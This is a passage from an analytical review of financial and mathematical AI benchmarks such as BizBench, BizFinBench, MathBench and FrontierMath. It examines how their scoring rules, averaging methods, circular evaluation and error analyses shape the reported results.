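| Quantity extraction | SEC-Num | 2,000 | Find the figure that matches a description | 79.3 |
| Program synthesis | FinCode | 121 | Solve a problem from a professional exam | 63.6 |
| Program synthesis | CodeFinQA | 844 | Calculate something from a report's text and tables | 78.8 |
| Program synthesis | CodeTAT-QA | 392 | Calculate something from a table | 90.6 |

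ConvFinQA, TAT-QA and FinQA are older sets of questions about company reports, which the designers cut down or converted. SEC-Num is a new set built from the machine-readable descriptions that American companies must attach to numbers they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It uses the descriptions as questions and the numbers as answers. In one item, a footnote lists a company's projected interest costs for each year from 2023 to 2027 and for later years, and the model must give the figure for 2026. Matching the fourth number to the fourth year takes careful reading but hardly any knowledge of finance.

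The top category of the pyramid groups tasks that test different skills. FinCode items come from practice exams for financial analysts and accountants and include no documents. CodeTAT-QA items come with a table, but one sample only requires subtracting a company's 2018 foreign income from its 2019 foreign income. FinCode therefore mainly tests finance, while CodeTAT-QA mainly tests whether a model can pick the right cells. GPT-4's scores on the two tasks are 27 points apart.

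The order of the levels is also doubtful. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues say that higher levels need increasingly complex capabilities, but 12 of their 16 models did better on CodeTAT-QA, which is in the top level, than on SEC-Num, which is one level below. Finding a number in a messy document can be harder than calculating with numbers from a tidy table.

### One item, line by line

One FinCode sample task is to calculate the net present value of a project, which is what its future payments are worth today minus what it costs. The project costs $500 now and pays $500 in year five and $500 in year ten. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of *C* dollars in year *t* is worth *C*/1.1^*t* today.

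| Line | Code | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `initial_investment = 500` | Stores the cost | 500 |
| 2 | `discount_rate = 0.1` | Stores the rate as a decimal | 0.1 |
| 3 | `pv = lambda year, cash_flow: cash_flow / ((1 + discount_rate) ** year)` | Defines a function that discounts any payment from any year | – |
| 4 | `npv = (pv(5, 500) + pv(10, 500)) - initial_investment` | Discounts both payments, adds them and subtracts the cost | 310.46 + 192.77 − 500 = 3.23 |
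| 5 | `round(npv)` | Rounds to the nearest dollar, as the question requires | 3 |

The first two lines copy figures from the question. Lines 3 and 4 require financial knowledge, and a model with no knowledge of discounting would probably answer $500.

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues give two reasons for asking for code. People who handle large sums need to be able to check how someone reached a figure, and the reasoning a model writes out in words is often not what produced its answer, whereas a program's output follows from its code. Code also leaves the arithmetic to the computer, so a model that knows what to calculate isn't marked wrong for an arithmetic error.

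*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite that scores knowledge, calculation and trading code separately, gives some support to that second reason. Models that worked through its calculation questions in text often identified the relevant formula but then made mistakes with arithmetic or units. Program synthesis removes most of the arithmetic mistakes, so researchers can learn more from the remaining errors about how well a model understands finance.

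### Tolerances and unit tests

In the program synthesis tasks, an answer is correct if it is within 1% of the reference. For the project above the reference is 3, so only answers between 2.97 and 3.03 pass. A program with the first four lines correct but no rounding would print 3.23 and fail.

The same rule can allow large dollar errors when the correct answer is large. In another FinCode item, the correct cost of a new factory building is $1,945,000. GPT-4 wrongly included $60,000 for demolishing an old building on the site, which accountants count as part of the cost of the land. Its answer was about 3% too high and was marked wrong. If the demolition had cost less than $19,450, the answer would have been marked correct despite the same mistake.

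FormulaEval has a stricter check, which runs the model's function and the reference function on 100 random inputs and requires their outputs to match every time. Suppose a model must calculate the real rate of return, which is the return after inflation. The exact formula divides one plus the interest rate by one plus the inflation rate, then subtracts one. A common shortcut subtracts inflation from the interest rate. With 5% interest and 3% inflation, the exact answer is 1.94% and the shortcut gives 2%. The two agree when inflation is zero, so a single test could miss the difference, but 100 random tests will almost certainly reveal it.

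FinCode, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA run each program on only one set of figures, so a program that uses the wrong method can pass if it happens to produce the right number.

### Three averages for GPT-4

BizBench's published total for GPT-4 is 84.6, the average of its eight task scores. Averaging over the three categories gives 85.2, and averaging over all 5,448 items gives about 83.0. These three totals are close, but the category scores change a lot.

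| | Domain knowledge | Quantity extraction | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | 90.1 | 87.9 | 77.7 |
| Average over items | 81.2 | 84.4 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 looks much better at knowledge than at program synthesis in the first row, but equally good at both in the second. Most of the difference between the rows comes from FormulaEval, whose 50 items count as much as FinKnow's 877 when scores are averaged by task.

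The choice of average can change a ranking when two models are close. GPT-3 leads Mixtral, an open model, by 70.4 to 69.9 when scores are averaged over tasks and by 72.7 to 70.6 over items, but Mixtral leads by 70.0 to 69.8 over categories. (The paper prints GPT-3's average over tasks as 72.3, which doesn't match the model's eight task scores.) *Finance Fundamentals*, a 600-question leaderboard from Kensho, the company behind BizBench, ranks models by their average across the three categories.

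Some task scores are also imprecise. GPT-4 answered 77 of FinCode's 121 items correctly, with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 72%. The standard error on SEC-Num, which has 2,000 items, is only 0.9 points.

Random guessing would score about 29% on FinKnow, because 418 of its questions have three options and 459 have four. If each model answered some questions correctly without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, GPT-4's score of 80.1 would mean that it answered about 72% of the questions without guessing. The weakest model, which scored 36.5, would have answered about a tenth without guessing.

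### Thirty-seven gaps in financial knowledge

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues reviewed all 44 of GPT-4's FinCode errors and found no mistakes in number extraction or code syntax. They attributed four errors to ambiguous questions, one to the wrong units, two to basic mathematics and the other 37 to gaps in business and financial knowledge. They conclude that better financial knowledge is the key to better performance. But GPT-4 scored 100 on FormulaEval and 80.1 on FinKnow, the two tasks meant to measure financial knowledge.

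One of the errors they print helps to explain this. The question asks for a company's cost of equity, which is the return its shareholders require, and it names the method to use, Gordon's growth model. The formula is

required return = next year's dividend / share price + growth rate

The last dividend was $2.50, the share price is $25, and the growth rate works out to 4%. Next year's dividend is therefore $2.60, and the required return is 2.60/25 + 4% = 10.4% + 4% = 14.4%. GPT-4 calculated 2.50/25 × 1.04 and stopped at 10.4%. That equals 2.60/25, so GPT-4 had the first term right and left out the growth rate. The paper instead describes two mistakes, using the wrong dividend and multiplying where it should have added.

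This is a formula error, and FormulaEval is meant to test formulas. However, it covers only 50, and 36 of those belong to four groups built mostly around financial statements. The prompt also gives the model a lot of help. For earnings per share, it includes the function name, the number of shares and working code for net income, so the model only has to divide net income by the number of shares. In FinCode, the model must decide which formula applies and work out its inputs.

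GPT-4 made the factory error because it didn't know, or didn't apply, the accounting rule about demolition, not because the costs were hard to add up. FinKnow could in principle test that rule, since 149 of its 877 questions are on professional accounting. But another 310 are on microeconomics and business ethics, which are little use for calculating the cost of a building. FinKnow's questions also only require the model to recognise the right option.

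An exam problem may also need more than one piece of knowledge. If GPT-4 had an 80% chance of knowing any given fact, and each FinCode problem needed two unrelated facts, it would solve 64% of them, close to its actual score of 63.6. The close match is a coincidence, since nobody has counted the facts in each problem, but the calculation shows that the two scores are compatible.

Interpreting the knowledge score more narrowly than its name suggests resolves most of the puzzle. GPT-4 could complete common formulas when the prompt specified which one to write, and it could recognise most facts from exams. Neither ability guarantees that it will apply the right rule to a problem when the prompt doesn't specify the rule.

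The number 37 may also be unreliable. The paper reports no check by a second rater, and "gaps in knowledge" seems to cover whatever the other labels don't. Some of the questions may also be flawed. A sample FinCode item asks for a company's corrected profit after an audit found errors in inventory and depreciation, but the word "Overstated" is printed only once, between the two errors. The reference program subtracts both amounts and gets $58,500. A model that read both as overstated would correctly add the depreciation back and get $186,500, and a rater might well attribute that answer to poor accounting.

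Even if all 37 labels are right, they come from FinCode, the task where financial knowledge matters most. FinCode has no documents to search, so extraction errors were bound to be rare. CodeFinQA items contain about 200 numbers on average, and in a sample of 50 wrong programs by CodeLlama-34B, an open model trained on code, 29 had extraction errors and 23 had formula errors (some had both). The paper doesn't sort GPT-4's errors on CodeFinQA (about 179) or CodeTAT-QA (about 37) by cause. The conclusion that knowledge was the bottleneck is therefore based on 44 of GPT-4's roughly 260 program synthesis errors.

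### Is code easier to check?

The error analysis is good evidence for the designers' case. They could say where GPT-4 went wrong because each program shows which figures it used and what it did with them. One CodeFinQA question is what share of its floor space a company owns. GPT-4's program sets the owned area to 4,530, and anyone with the table can see that this figure covers only the United States and that the total is 6,947.

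Somebody still has to check the program, because the faulty one runs without any warning and prints 0.49 instead of 0.74. Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoCA-Agent* that programs with a wrong cell, a flipped sign or a percentage off by a factor of 100 all run without errors. Their system lists the facts, formulas and units that an answer depends on, has several copies of a model support or dispute each one, and only then writes the program. It also applies simple checks, such as whether the program for a ratio contains a division. BizBench's scoring program checks only the final number.

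Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues say their belief that answers written as code are easier to audit comes from their own experience and may not hold everywhere. Language models also wrote or rewrote many of the reference programs, and the designers generally accepted a program if it produced the reference answer. They warn that some of these programs may reach the right answer by an incorrect method, which is a problem for a suite meant to make the method visible.

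They also admit that coding may be an artificial requirement, because many financial professionals can't code. The scores suggest that coding skill affects the results. CodeLlama-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B with extra training on code, did worse than the original on FinKnow (36.5 against 41.7) and on the TAT-QA extraction task (77.4 against 83.1), but much better on CodeTAT-QA (70.9 against 37.0). Since it knew less finance and was worse at finding figures, this gain probably came largely from better coding rather than better financial reasoning. On FinCode, where the finance is harder, it gained only 3.3 points, or four questions.

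Stronger models have little trouble with ordinary Python, as GPT-4 showed by making no syntax errors on FinCode, but an unfamiliar software framework can still be an obstacle. In QuantEval's coding task, models write trading strategies that must run in a particular system for testing strategies on past prices. The table gives results for some of the 13 models, all prompted to reason step by step.

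| | Knowledge | Calculation | Strategies that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0 | 43.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 38.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.7 | 44.0 | 0 |
| Human experts | 91.8 | 89.1 | 100 |

DeepSeek-R1 was second only to GPT-5 on calculation, but none of the strategies it wrote ran. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task may measure familiarity with the framework as well as financial reasoning. A strategy can also run but make no financial sense, so they compare each strategy's results with those of an expert's version. GPT-5's annual returns were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for human experts.

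The prompt also affects the gap between categories. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-5's knowledge score hardly changed, at 82.8, but its calculation score fell from 55.0 to 33.8, widening the gap between the two from 29 points to 49.

### Newer models on BizBench's code tasks

Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on test sets from the three program synthesis tasks, first with the original questions and a lenient marking rule. After they corrected some of the questions and tightened the tolerance to 0.2%, its score rose from 83.0 to 95.7 on FinCode, from 89.6 to 93.8 on CodeTAT-QA and from 60.9 to 87.4 on CodeFinQA.

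R1's first CodeFinQA score is 18 points below GPT-4's, although R1 is a much later model. BizBench included three worked examples in GPT-4's prompt, which would have shown it whether to answer in percentages or decimals, so the gap probably doesn't mean that R1 was worse at finance. Much of R1's later gain may come from questions that specified which format to use. The FinCode set had only 47 items, so each was worth about two points.

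By 2025, models were close to saturating the corrected versions of these tasks, including the task on which GPT-4 had scored lowest. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues found that training a small model on some of the tasks improved its performance on certain others but not on CodeFinQA.

### Suites of language tasks

Earlier financial suites sorted tasks by the kind of language processing. FLUE (2022) has five tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, classifying news headlines, recognising names, finding the boundaries of a document's parts, and answering questions. FLARE, a suite in PIXIU (2023), adds predicting whether share prices will rise or fall.

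These labels are easy to verify, but they describe only the output and don't specify what the model needs to know. "Profits fell less than analysts expected" is good news for shareholders, and a model that labels it positive may understand expectations or may just have seen many similar headlines. Most of these tasks involve no calculation, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can work with a set of accounts.

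*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) aims to be a broader suite. In later work, Kang and colleagues group it with benchmarks of financial language understanding, while another team groups it with benchmarks of numerical reasoning and complex decisions. Both groupings could be right, since the suite covers many kinds of task.

### BizFinBench: categories from users' questions

*BizFinBench* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is based on questions from users of a Chinese investment app. Finance experts identified nine types that made up over 90% of the questions. (One passage of the paper mentions ten types, but its abstract and tables list nine.) GPT-4o sorted the questions and wrote extra ones for the rarer types, and three experts had to agree on every item. The suite has 6,781 items in five categories. The table gives the category averages of OpenAI's o3, which had the best overall score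 of the 25 models.

| Category | Tasks | Metric | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Financial knowledge; describing data | Judge score | 94.9 |
| Reasoning | Causes of price changes; reasoning about time; using tools | Accuracy for two, judge score for one | 83.6 |
| Information extraction | Recognising names | Accuracy | 65.1 |
| Numerical calculation | Financial calculation | Accuracy | 61.3 |
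| Prediction and recognition | Emotion; share prices | Accuracy | 48.9 |

As in LawBench, the metrics explain part of the order of the tasks. Question answering looks easiest partly because both of its tasks use judge scores, which are marks that another language model gives to open answers. The model o3 averages 93 on the three judged tasks and 64 on the six scored by accuracy. Lu and colleagues compared their judging method with expert marks for one model's answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation with the expert marks was 0.87 for using tools but only 0.57 for describing data, the task on which o3 scored 98.6.

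Some low scores probably come from the test set-up. Models had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed format within 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and Lu and colleagues say that their program sometimes failed to find an answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored 16.3 on the causes of price changes, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1. The larger model's low score is more likely due to answers the program couldn't read than to a lack of knowledge.

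*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the same company, replaces the five categories with groups based on business situation. Explaining a price change moves from "reasoning" to "business information provenance", which covers answering customers' enquiries. Describing data also moves there, from question answering. Two financial experts took the test as well. The paper's main table lists only task scores, from which these averages are calculated.

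| Business situation | Tasks | GPT-5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business information provenance | 3 | 71.1 | 95.0 |
| Financial logic reasoning | 3 | 78.4 | 97.2 |
| Stakeholder feature perception | 2 | 36.5 | 77.0 |
| Real-time market discernment | 1 | 32.1 | 32.3 |

GPT-5 scored lowest at reading the market, a category that consists of predicting closing share prices to within 1%, but the experts were no better at it. The gap between GPT-5 and the experts is largest in "stakeholder feature perception", which combines judging users' sentiment with ranking companies from their reports.

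Overall, GPT-5 scored 61.5, Gemini 3 scored 61.3 and the experts scored 84.8. The paper treats 84.8 as the standard for practical use, which is strange because that score includes the experts' poor share-price predictions. Without that task, the experts average 91.3 and GPT-5 averages 65.2.

A few of the other scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1 scored 21.7 on financial calculation, but 54.2 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4's overall average from 39.5 to 13.7. Swings this large suggest that the scores depend heavily on how a model responds to the prompt, and not only on its financial ability.

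In a tenth task, which doesn't count towards the average, six models invested simulated money at real market prices. GPT-5 had the worst result, losing 13.8%. DeepSeek-R1, which averaged only 41.5 on the questions, gained 47.3%, although at one point it was down 53% from its peak. A simple rule of buying the five shares that had recently risen most gained 101.7% over the same period. One period of trading is weak evidence of skill, so these results neither support nor undermine the other scores.

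Like *BizFinBench.v2*, *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) takes its categories from practice. Finance experts defined its nine categories of analysts' work.

### BizCompass: fields of knowledge and professional roles

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *BizCompass* to find out which kinds of knowledge a model needs for which jobs. It has 6,406 knowledge questions in four fields (finance, economics, statistics and operations management) and 8,449 job questions on three professions (analyst, trader and consultant). The knowledge questions come from articles in 82 academic journals, and the job questions come mainly from company documents and textbooks for practitioners.

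Each question in BizCompass belongs to either a field or a profession. The paper calls this a dual-axis design, but the two axes don't cross as they do in the grid of the revised Bloom's taxonomy. No set of questions tests, for example, the statistics that a trader needs. To connect the two halves, Hao and colleagues look at whether the models that do well on a field also do well on a job task.

Across 23 models, scores on some tasks in risk and portfolio management correlated more closely with scores in statistics and operations management than with scores in finance and economics. It would be odd if managing a portfolio depended less on finance than on operations management. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so nearly all the scores will rise together, and small differences between correlations across so few models may mean nothing. Showing that a field matters for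 a job would require teaching a model the field and testing whether it got better at the job.

Hao and colleagues trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on a set of finance questions. Its accuracy on single-answer multiple-choice finance questions rose from 38.9% to 51.2%, but its marks for open answers hardly changed, rising from 2.77 to 2.79. Training on a different finance dataset made it slightly worse at both. A model can therefore score higher on a knowledge category without getting better at explaining its answers, even within the same field.

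The main results cover the best model from each company's series. On the knowledge questions, Gemini scored between 82% and 88% in all four fields, and GPT between 79% and 84%. Llama scored much lower, with 53% in finance and 63% in economics. Scores on the open questions differed much less between models. GPT-4o marked these answers, apparently out of five, and every GPT and Gemini average was at least 4.9.

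The main table groups the tasks by metric, with one average for the eight tasks scored by accuracy, another for the three scored by ROUGE, and two more for those that GPT-4o marked. This avoids mixing metrics, but without separate scores for analysts, traders and consultants, readers can't tell from the table which profession a model would suit. The ranking also depends on the metric. The best GPT model beats Llama by 79.9 to 60.2 on accuracy but loses by 24.3 to 25.2 on ROUGE.

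## Mathematical suites: school stage, theory and application

MathBench scores every item as either right or wrong, so its averages include no ROUGE scores or judge-model ratings. But the rule for counting an item as right changes between primary and middle school, and most models' scores on applied problems fall sharply at the same point.

### Five stages and two halves

*MathBench* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts 3,709 items in Chinese and English into arithmetic and four school stages. Each item also has tags for its subject area, such as algebra, and its topic, such as quadratic equations. The theory part of the suite has 2,209 items on definitions, formulas and their consequences, and the application part has 1,500 problems.

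| Stage | Theory items | Application items | Answer to application items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | – | 300 | Written |
| Primary school | 317 | 300 | Written |
| Middle school | 509 | 300 | Multiple choice |
| High school | 751 | 300 | Multiple choice |
| College | 632 | 300 | Multiple choice |

All the theory items are multiple choice, typically with four options. Two invented items on quadratic equations show the difference between the halves.

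*Theory:* When does *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, with *a* not zero, have two equal roots? (A) *b*² − 4*ac* > 0 (B) *b*² − 4*ac* = 0 (C) *b*² − 4*ac* < 0 (D) *b* = 0

*Application:* For which value of *k* does *x*² − 6*x* + *k* = 0 have two equal roots? (A) 3 (B) 6 (C) 9 (D) 36

The theory item only requires remembering a rule. In the application item, a solver can use the same rule, set 36 − 4*k* equal to zero and get *k* = 9. But someone who doesn't know the rule could try the options and notice that *x*² − 6*x* + 9 is (*x* − 3)². A correct answer to an application item therefore doesn't prove that the solver knows the theory.

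The theory items come from textbooks and the internet. Most of the application items for later school stages come from exams and competitions, such as the Gaokao (China's university entrance exam) and the American SAT. The primary-school problems are versions of GSM8K's test questions. GPT-4 translated some into Chinese, and the designers changed the numbers in others. Liu and colleagues warn of possible contamination in the roughly 19% of items taken from open datasets, but they list these GSM8K versions as their own items.

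The finer tags leave some groups very small. For instance, only nine of the English middle-school theory items cover probability and statistics, so each one accounts for about 11 percentage points of that group's accuracy score.

### Circular evaluation

Liu and colleagues used circular evaluation to score chat models on the multiple-choice items. They gave the model each four-option item four times, shifting the options one place each time, and counted the item as correct only if the model was right every time. In the theory item above, the correct letter would be B, then A, D and C.

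This stops a model from gaining much by luck or by favouring one letter. A model that always answers A is right once in four attempts and scores zero. One that picks a letter at random each time has a chance of

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256

of getting an item right, so its expected score is about 0.4% instead of the usual 25%.

Rotation does not protect against guesses based on the options' content. A model that always picks the largest number will pick it in all four versions. If the largest number is correct in a quarter of the items, the model still scores 25%.

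The rule also penalizes a model that can solve a problem but sometimes makes mistakes. If its chance of answering each version correctly is *p*, and the four attempts are independent, its score is *p*⁴.

| Chance of being right on one version | Circular score with independent attempts |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 65.6% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that gets one version right is more likely to get the others right. If a model chose the same answer whatever the order of the options, its circular score would equal its ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that stronger models' scores fell less under circular evaluation, which suggests their answers were more consistent.

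### The gap between theory and application

The table gives the scores of three of the 29 chat and mathematical models in the main results.

| | Arithmetic | Primary | Middle | High | College | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, theory | – | 92.2 | 88.3 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, application | 77.7 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 70.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, theory | – | 86.0 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
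| Claude 3 Opus, application | 85.7 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5, theory | – | 70.1 | 56.7 | 47.3 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3.5, application | 72.7 | 72.3 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 41.0 |

GPT-4o had the highest average on both the theory and application halves. The gap between its two scores is widest at college stage, where it scored 85.6 on theory and 54.0 on application. Both scores come from multiple-choice items under circular evaluation, so the comparison is much fairer than most in LawBench. The 95% interval for the gap is about 25 to 38 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

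Even so, the gap may reflect the scoring rule as well as the difference between knowing and applying. A model must answer all four versions of an item correctly, and repeating a whole calculation leaves more room for slips than repeating a definition. An item that GPT-4o solved in three versions out of four counts the same as one it never solved, so its ordinary accuracy could have been anywhere from 54% to 88.5% on the college problems and from 85.6% to 96.4% on college theory. These ranges overlap slightly, so the scores alone can't show how large the gap would be if each item were asked once.

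The models also rank in nearly the same order on the theory and application halves. Liu and colleagues report no significant change in rank, and the rank correlation calculated from their table is about 0.96. InternLM2-Chat-20B had the largest difference, ranking 11th on application and 18th on theory. Application problems are clearly harder for these models, but the scores give little reason to think that theory and application are separate abilities.

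The order of some leading models changes more when the items are divided by language. Claude 3 Opus beats Qwen-Max 72.1 to 64.9 on the English items but loses 63.9 to 71.5 on the Chinese ones. The English and Chinese items come from different exams, so the reversal may reflect familiarity with a country's syllabus as well as its language.

School stage is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for models. Liu and colleagues call arithmetic the foundation of the other stages, yet 21 of the 29 models scored lower on arithmetic than on primary-school word problems. When they let InternLM2-Chat-7B run code, its arithmetic score rose from 53.0 to 87.3, but its score on college problems fell slightly. For this model, at least, the low arithmetic score was largely due to calculating without code.

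On theory questions, 17 of the 29 models did better at the college stage than at the high-school stage. Language could explain part of this, because 63% of the high-school theory questions are in Chinese, compared with half of the college ones.

### Do models collapse after primary school?

Liu and colleagues describe a drastic decline in application scores from middle school onwards. They suggest that models are good at problems they can solve by direct computation, pattern recognition or memorised basics, but poor at more complex ones. GPT-3.5 seems to fit this description, as its score falls from 72.3 at primary school to 27.3 at middle school.

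But the test itself changes between primary and middle school. Primary-school problems require a written answer, and the prompt includes worked examples of similar problems. Middle-school problems are multiple choice, chat models get no worked examples, and a model must solve each problem four times. The source also changes, from versions of a well-known dataset to exam questions.

The theory half provides a useful comparison because its format stays the same.

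| Change from primary to middle school | Application | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −46.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −45.0 | −13.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −27.0 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4 | −23.3 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | −11.4 | −3.9 |

Theory scores also fall, but much less. The rest of the drop in application scores may come from the change in format, or applied problems may get harder faster than theory does. Circular evaluation could in principle produce the whole drop without any loss of ability. If GPT-3.5 had a 72.3% chance of solving each of the four versions of a middle-school problem, the same as its primary-school score, and its attempts were independent, it would score 0.723⁴, or 27.3%, which is its actual score. The exact match is a coincidence, and the assumption of independence is extreme.

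The scores of base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant, provide another check. Liu and colleagues scored these models by perplexity, taking the most probable option under the model as its answer, and apparently didn't rotate the options in the application items. Llama-2-7B scored 9.0 on primary-school problems, 27.0 on middle-school problems and 31.7 on college problems. It almost certainly wasn't better at college mathematics than at primary-school mathematics, since it could get about 25% by guessing once the questions had four options.

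The base and chat versions of Qwen-72B both scored 71.7 on primary-school problems, but on college problems the base version scored 51.3 and the chat version 19.0. Correcting for guessing lowers the base version's college score to about 35%, which is still above the chat version's. The difference in marking is a more likely cause than chat training having damaged the model's mathematics, because the two versions had identical primary-school scores.

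Comparing ordinary accuracy on the same items could settle the question, but MathBench's table of accuracy scores is unreliable. Most of its rows for open models repeat the circular scores exactly. It also lists GPT-4o's arithmetic score as 91.9 instead of 77.7, although the two scores should match because arithmetic items have no options to rotate.

GPT-4o's application score still falls when the format is constant, from 76.3 at middle school to 59.0 at high school and 54.0 at college. Later stages seem to be harder, but the largest drop is between middle and high school, and the scores don't establish a sudden loss of ability after primary school.

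Liu and colleagues also say that differences between models grow with difficulty, but their example shows this only in relative terms. Llama-3-8B beat ChatGLM3-6B by 44% in arithmetic and 724% at college stage, while its lead in points shrank from 16.7 to 12.3. The college percentage is so large only because ChatGLM3-6B scored 1.7 at that stage.

### Why models got items wrong

Liu and colleagues examined seven models' answers to 80 theory questions and 100 application questions. They attributed 49.5% of the errors to misunderstood concepts, 33.4% to flawed reasoning, 9.6% to answering something other than the question, and 4.0% to running out of space. The rest included answers with no explanation and answers that matched none of the options.

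Conceptual errors made up 78% of errors on theory questions and 49.5% of errors overall, so their share on application questions must be below 49.5%. It would be about 21% if the two kinds of question produced equal numbers of errors. The difference gives some support to the distinction between theory and application, but it partly results from how the designers wrote the questions. A theory question with little or no calculation leaves little room for other kinds of error.

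Liu and colleagues interpret the errors as evidence that models lack basic knowledge, and adding relevant textbook knowledge to the prompt slightly raised one model's score. But their examples show that it is hard to attribute an error to a single cause. One question asks which of four circles intersects the parabola *x*² = *y* + 4 at the most points. The model's response begins with a plan to substitute one equation into another, then gives the number of intersections for each circle without solving anything. The correct answer is the circle of radius 3, which intersects the parabola at four points, but the model picks the circle of radius 4, which intersects it at three. Liu and colleagues say that the model identified the roots correctly and made a mistake afterwards, although its response contains no roots.

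In another example, the model runs out of space while calculating a probability for a sample of six values. The paper classifies this as a length error and describes the model's grasp of the ideas as clear. But the model had already made a mistake that more space wouldn't have fixed. It required exactly two of the six values to be below the median and exactly five to be above it, which would take seven values.

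### Sorting by difficulty or topic

MATH, a 2021 collection of competition problems, uses five difficulty levels instead of school stages. Liu and colleagues object that these levels depend on annotators' subjective judgments. The levels also don't show whether a problem is hard because it needs an obscure theorem, a clever idea or just many steps. But problems at every level require the same kind of final answer, so a fall in scores from one level to the next can't be due to a change in answer format.

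A school curriculum can also supply much finer categories than MathBench's stages. *MathCAMPS* uses 44 standards for kindergarten to eighth grade from the Common Core, an American curriculum. It represents each standard as a set of formal rules from which a program can generate new problems. A teacher can look up what each standard covers, so a low score on one points to a specific part of the syllabus.

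Gholami Davoodi, Mousavi Davoudi and Pezeshkpour (2024), in *LLMs Are Not Intelligent Thinkers*, sorted 1,958 questions by topic. Their benchmark, the Mathematical Topics Tree (MaTT), has 12 main topics based on Wikipedia's lists of mathematics topics, and its subtopics follow textbooks' tables of contents. They wrote four answer options for each question and tested models both with and without them. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of the topics.

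| Topic | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| Statistics | 63.3 | 38.1 |
| Calculus and analysis | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| Number theory | 52.4 | 26.5 |
| All 12 topics | 54.0 | 38.1 |

With options, GPT-4 looks equally good at calculus and number theory. Without them, it is 23 points better at calculus. Its profile of strengths and weaknesses therefore depends on the format as well as the topic. (The logic scores without options fit a set of 28 questions, not the original 35, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same items.)

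Gholami Davoodi and colleagues also read GPT-4's explanations for the multiple-choice questions it got right, and judged only 53.3% of them complete. GPT-4 therefore gave both a correct answer and a complete explanation for about 29% of all questions. In linear programming, which involves finding the largest or smallest value that meets certain conditions, it often chose the largest or smallest option. Circular evaluation can't catch this kind of guess. The explanations may not show how GPT-4 reached its answers, but the drop in accuracy without options is independent evidence that the options helped.

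The 625 smallest branches of the tree average about three questions each, too few to support detailed conclusions. The paper names several sub-topics, such as conditional probability, in which the weaker models ChatGPT and Mistral beat GPT-4, and argues that researchers should therefore look beyond the main topics. Some of these results could easily be due to chance. If GPT-4 has a 54% chance of answering any question correctly and Mistral has a 23% chance, Mistral will still outscore GPT-4 on about one in ten sets of three questions.

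PyraMathBench (2026) divides mathematical ability into four cognitive aspects instead, which are as hard to check as Bloom's levels.

### FrontierMath's tiers

FrontierMath extends the scale beyond the normal school system. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Models can run Python code as they work and submit their answer as a short Python function. No tier uses multiple-choice questions, so the tiers are easier to compare with one another than MathBench's stages are.

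In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Low scores on the original version therefore partly reflected faulty questions. The corrected version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Of the 50 problems originally in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven.

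The tiers describe what a person would need to have studied, and early results showed that this can be misleading for models. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which led the benchmark's main developer to expect an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The smaller o3-mini later got similar FrontierMath scores but did much worse on olympiad problems. One possible reason is that the olympiad requires full proofs, while FrontierMath checks only the final answer.

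Tier 4 did not stay difficult for long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of the 48 problems tested. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that at least one AI system had solved each problem. This is less demanding than one model solving them all in a single run.

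### A scale that stops at college

By late 2026, AI systems could solve problems far harder than any in MathBench. Epoch AI says the Tier 4 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark can take experts weeks, and 量子位 reported that AI systems had solved each of them at least once by September.

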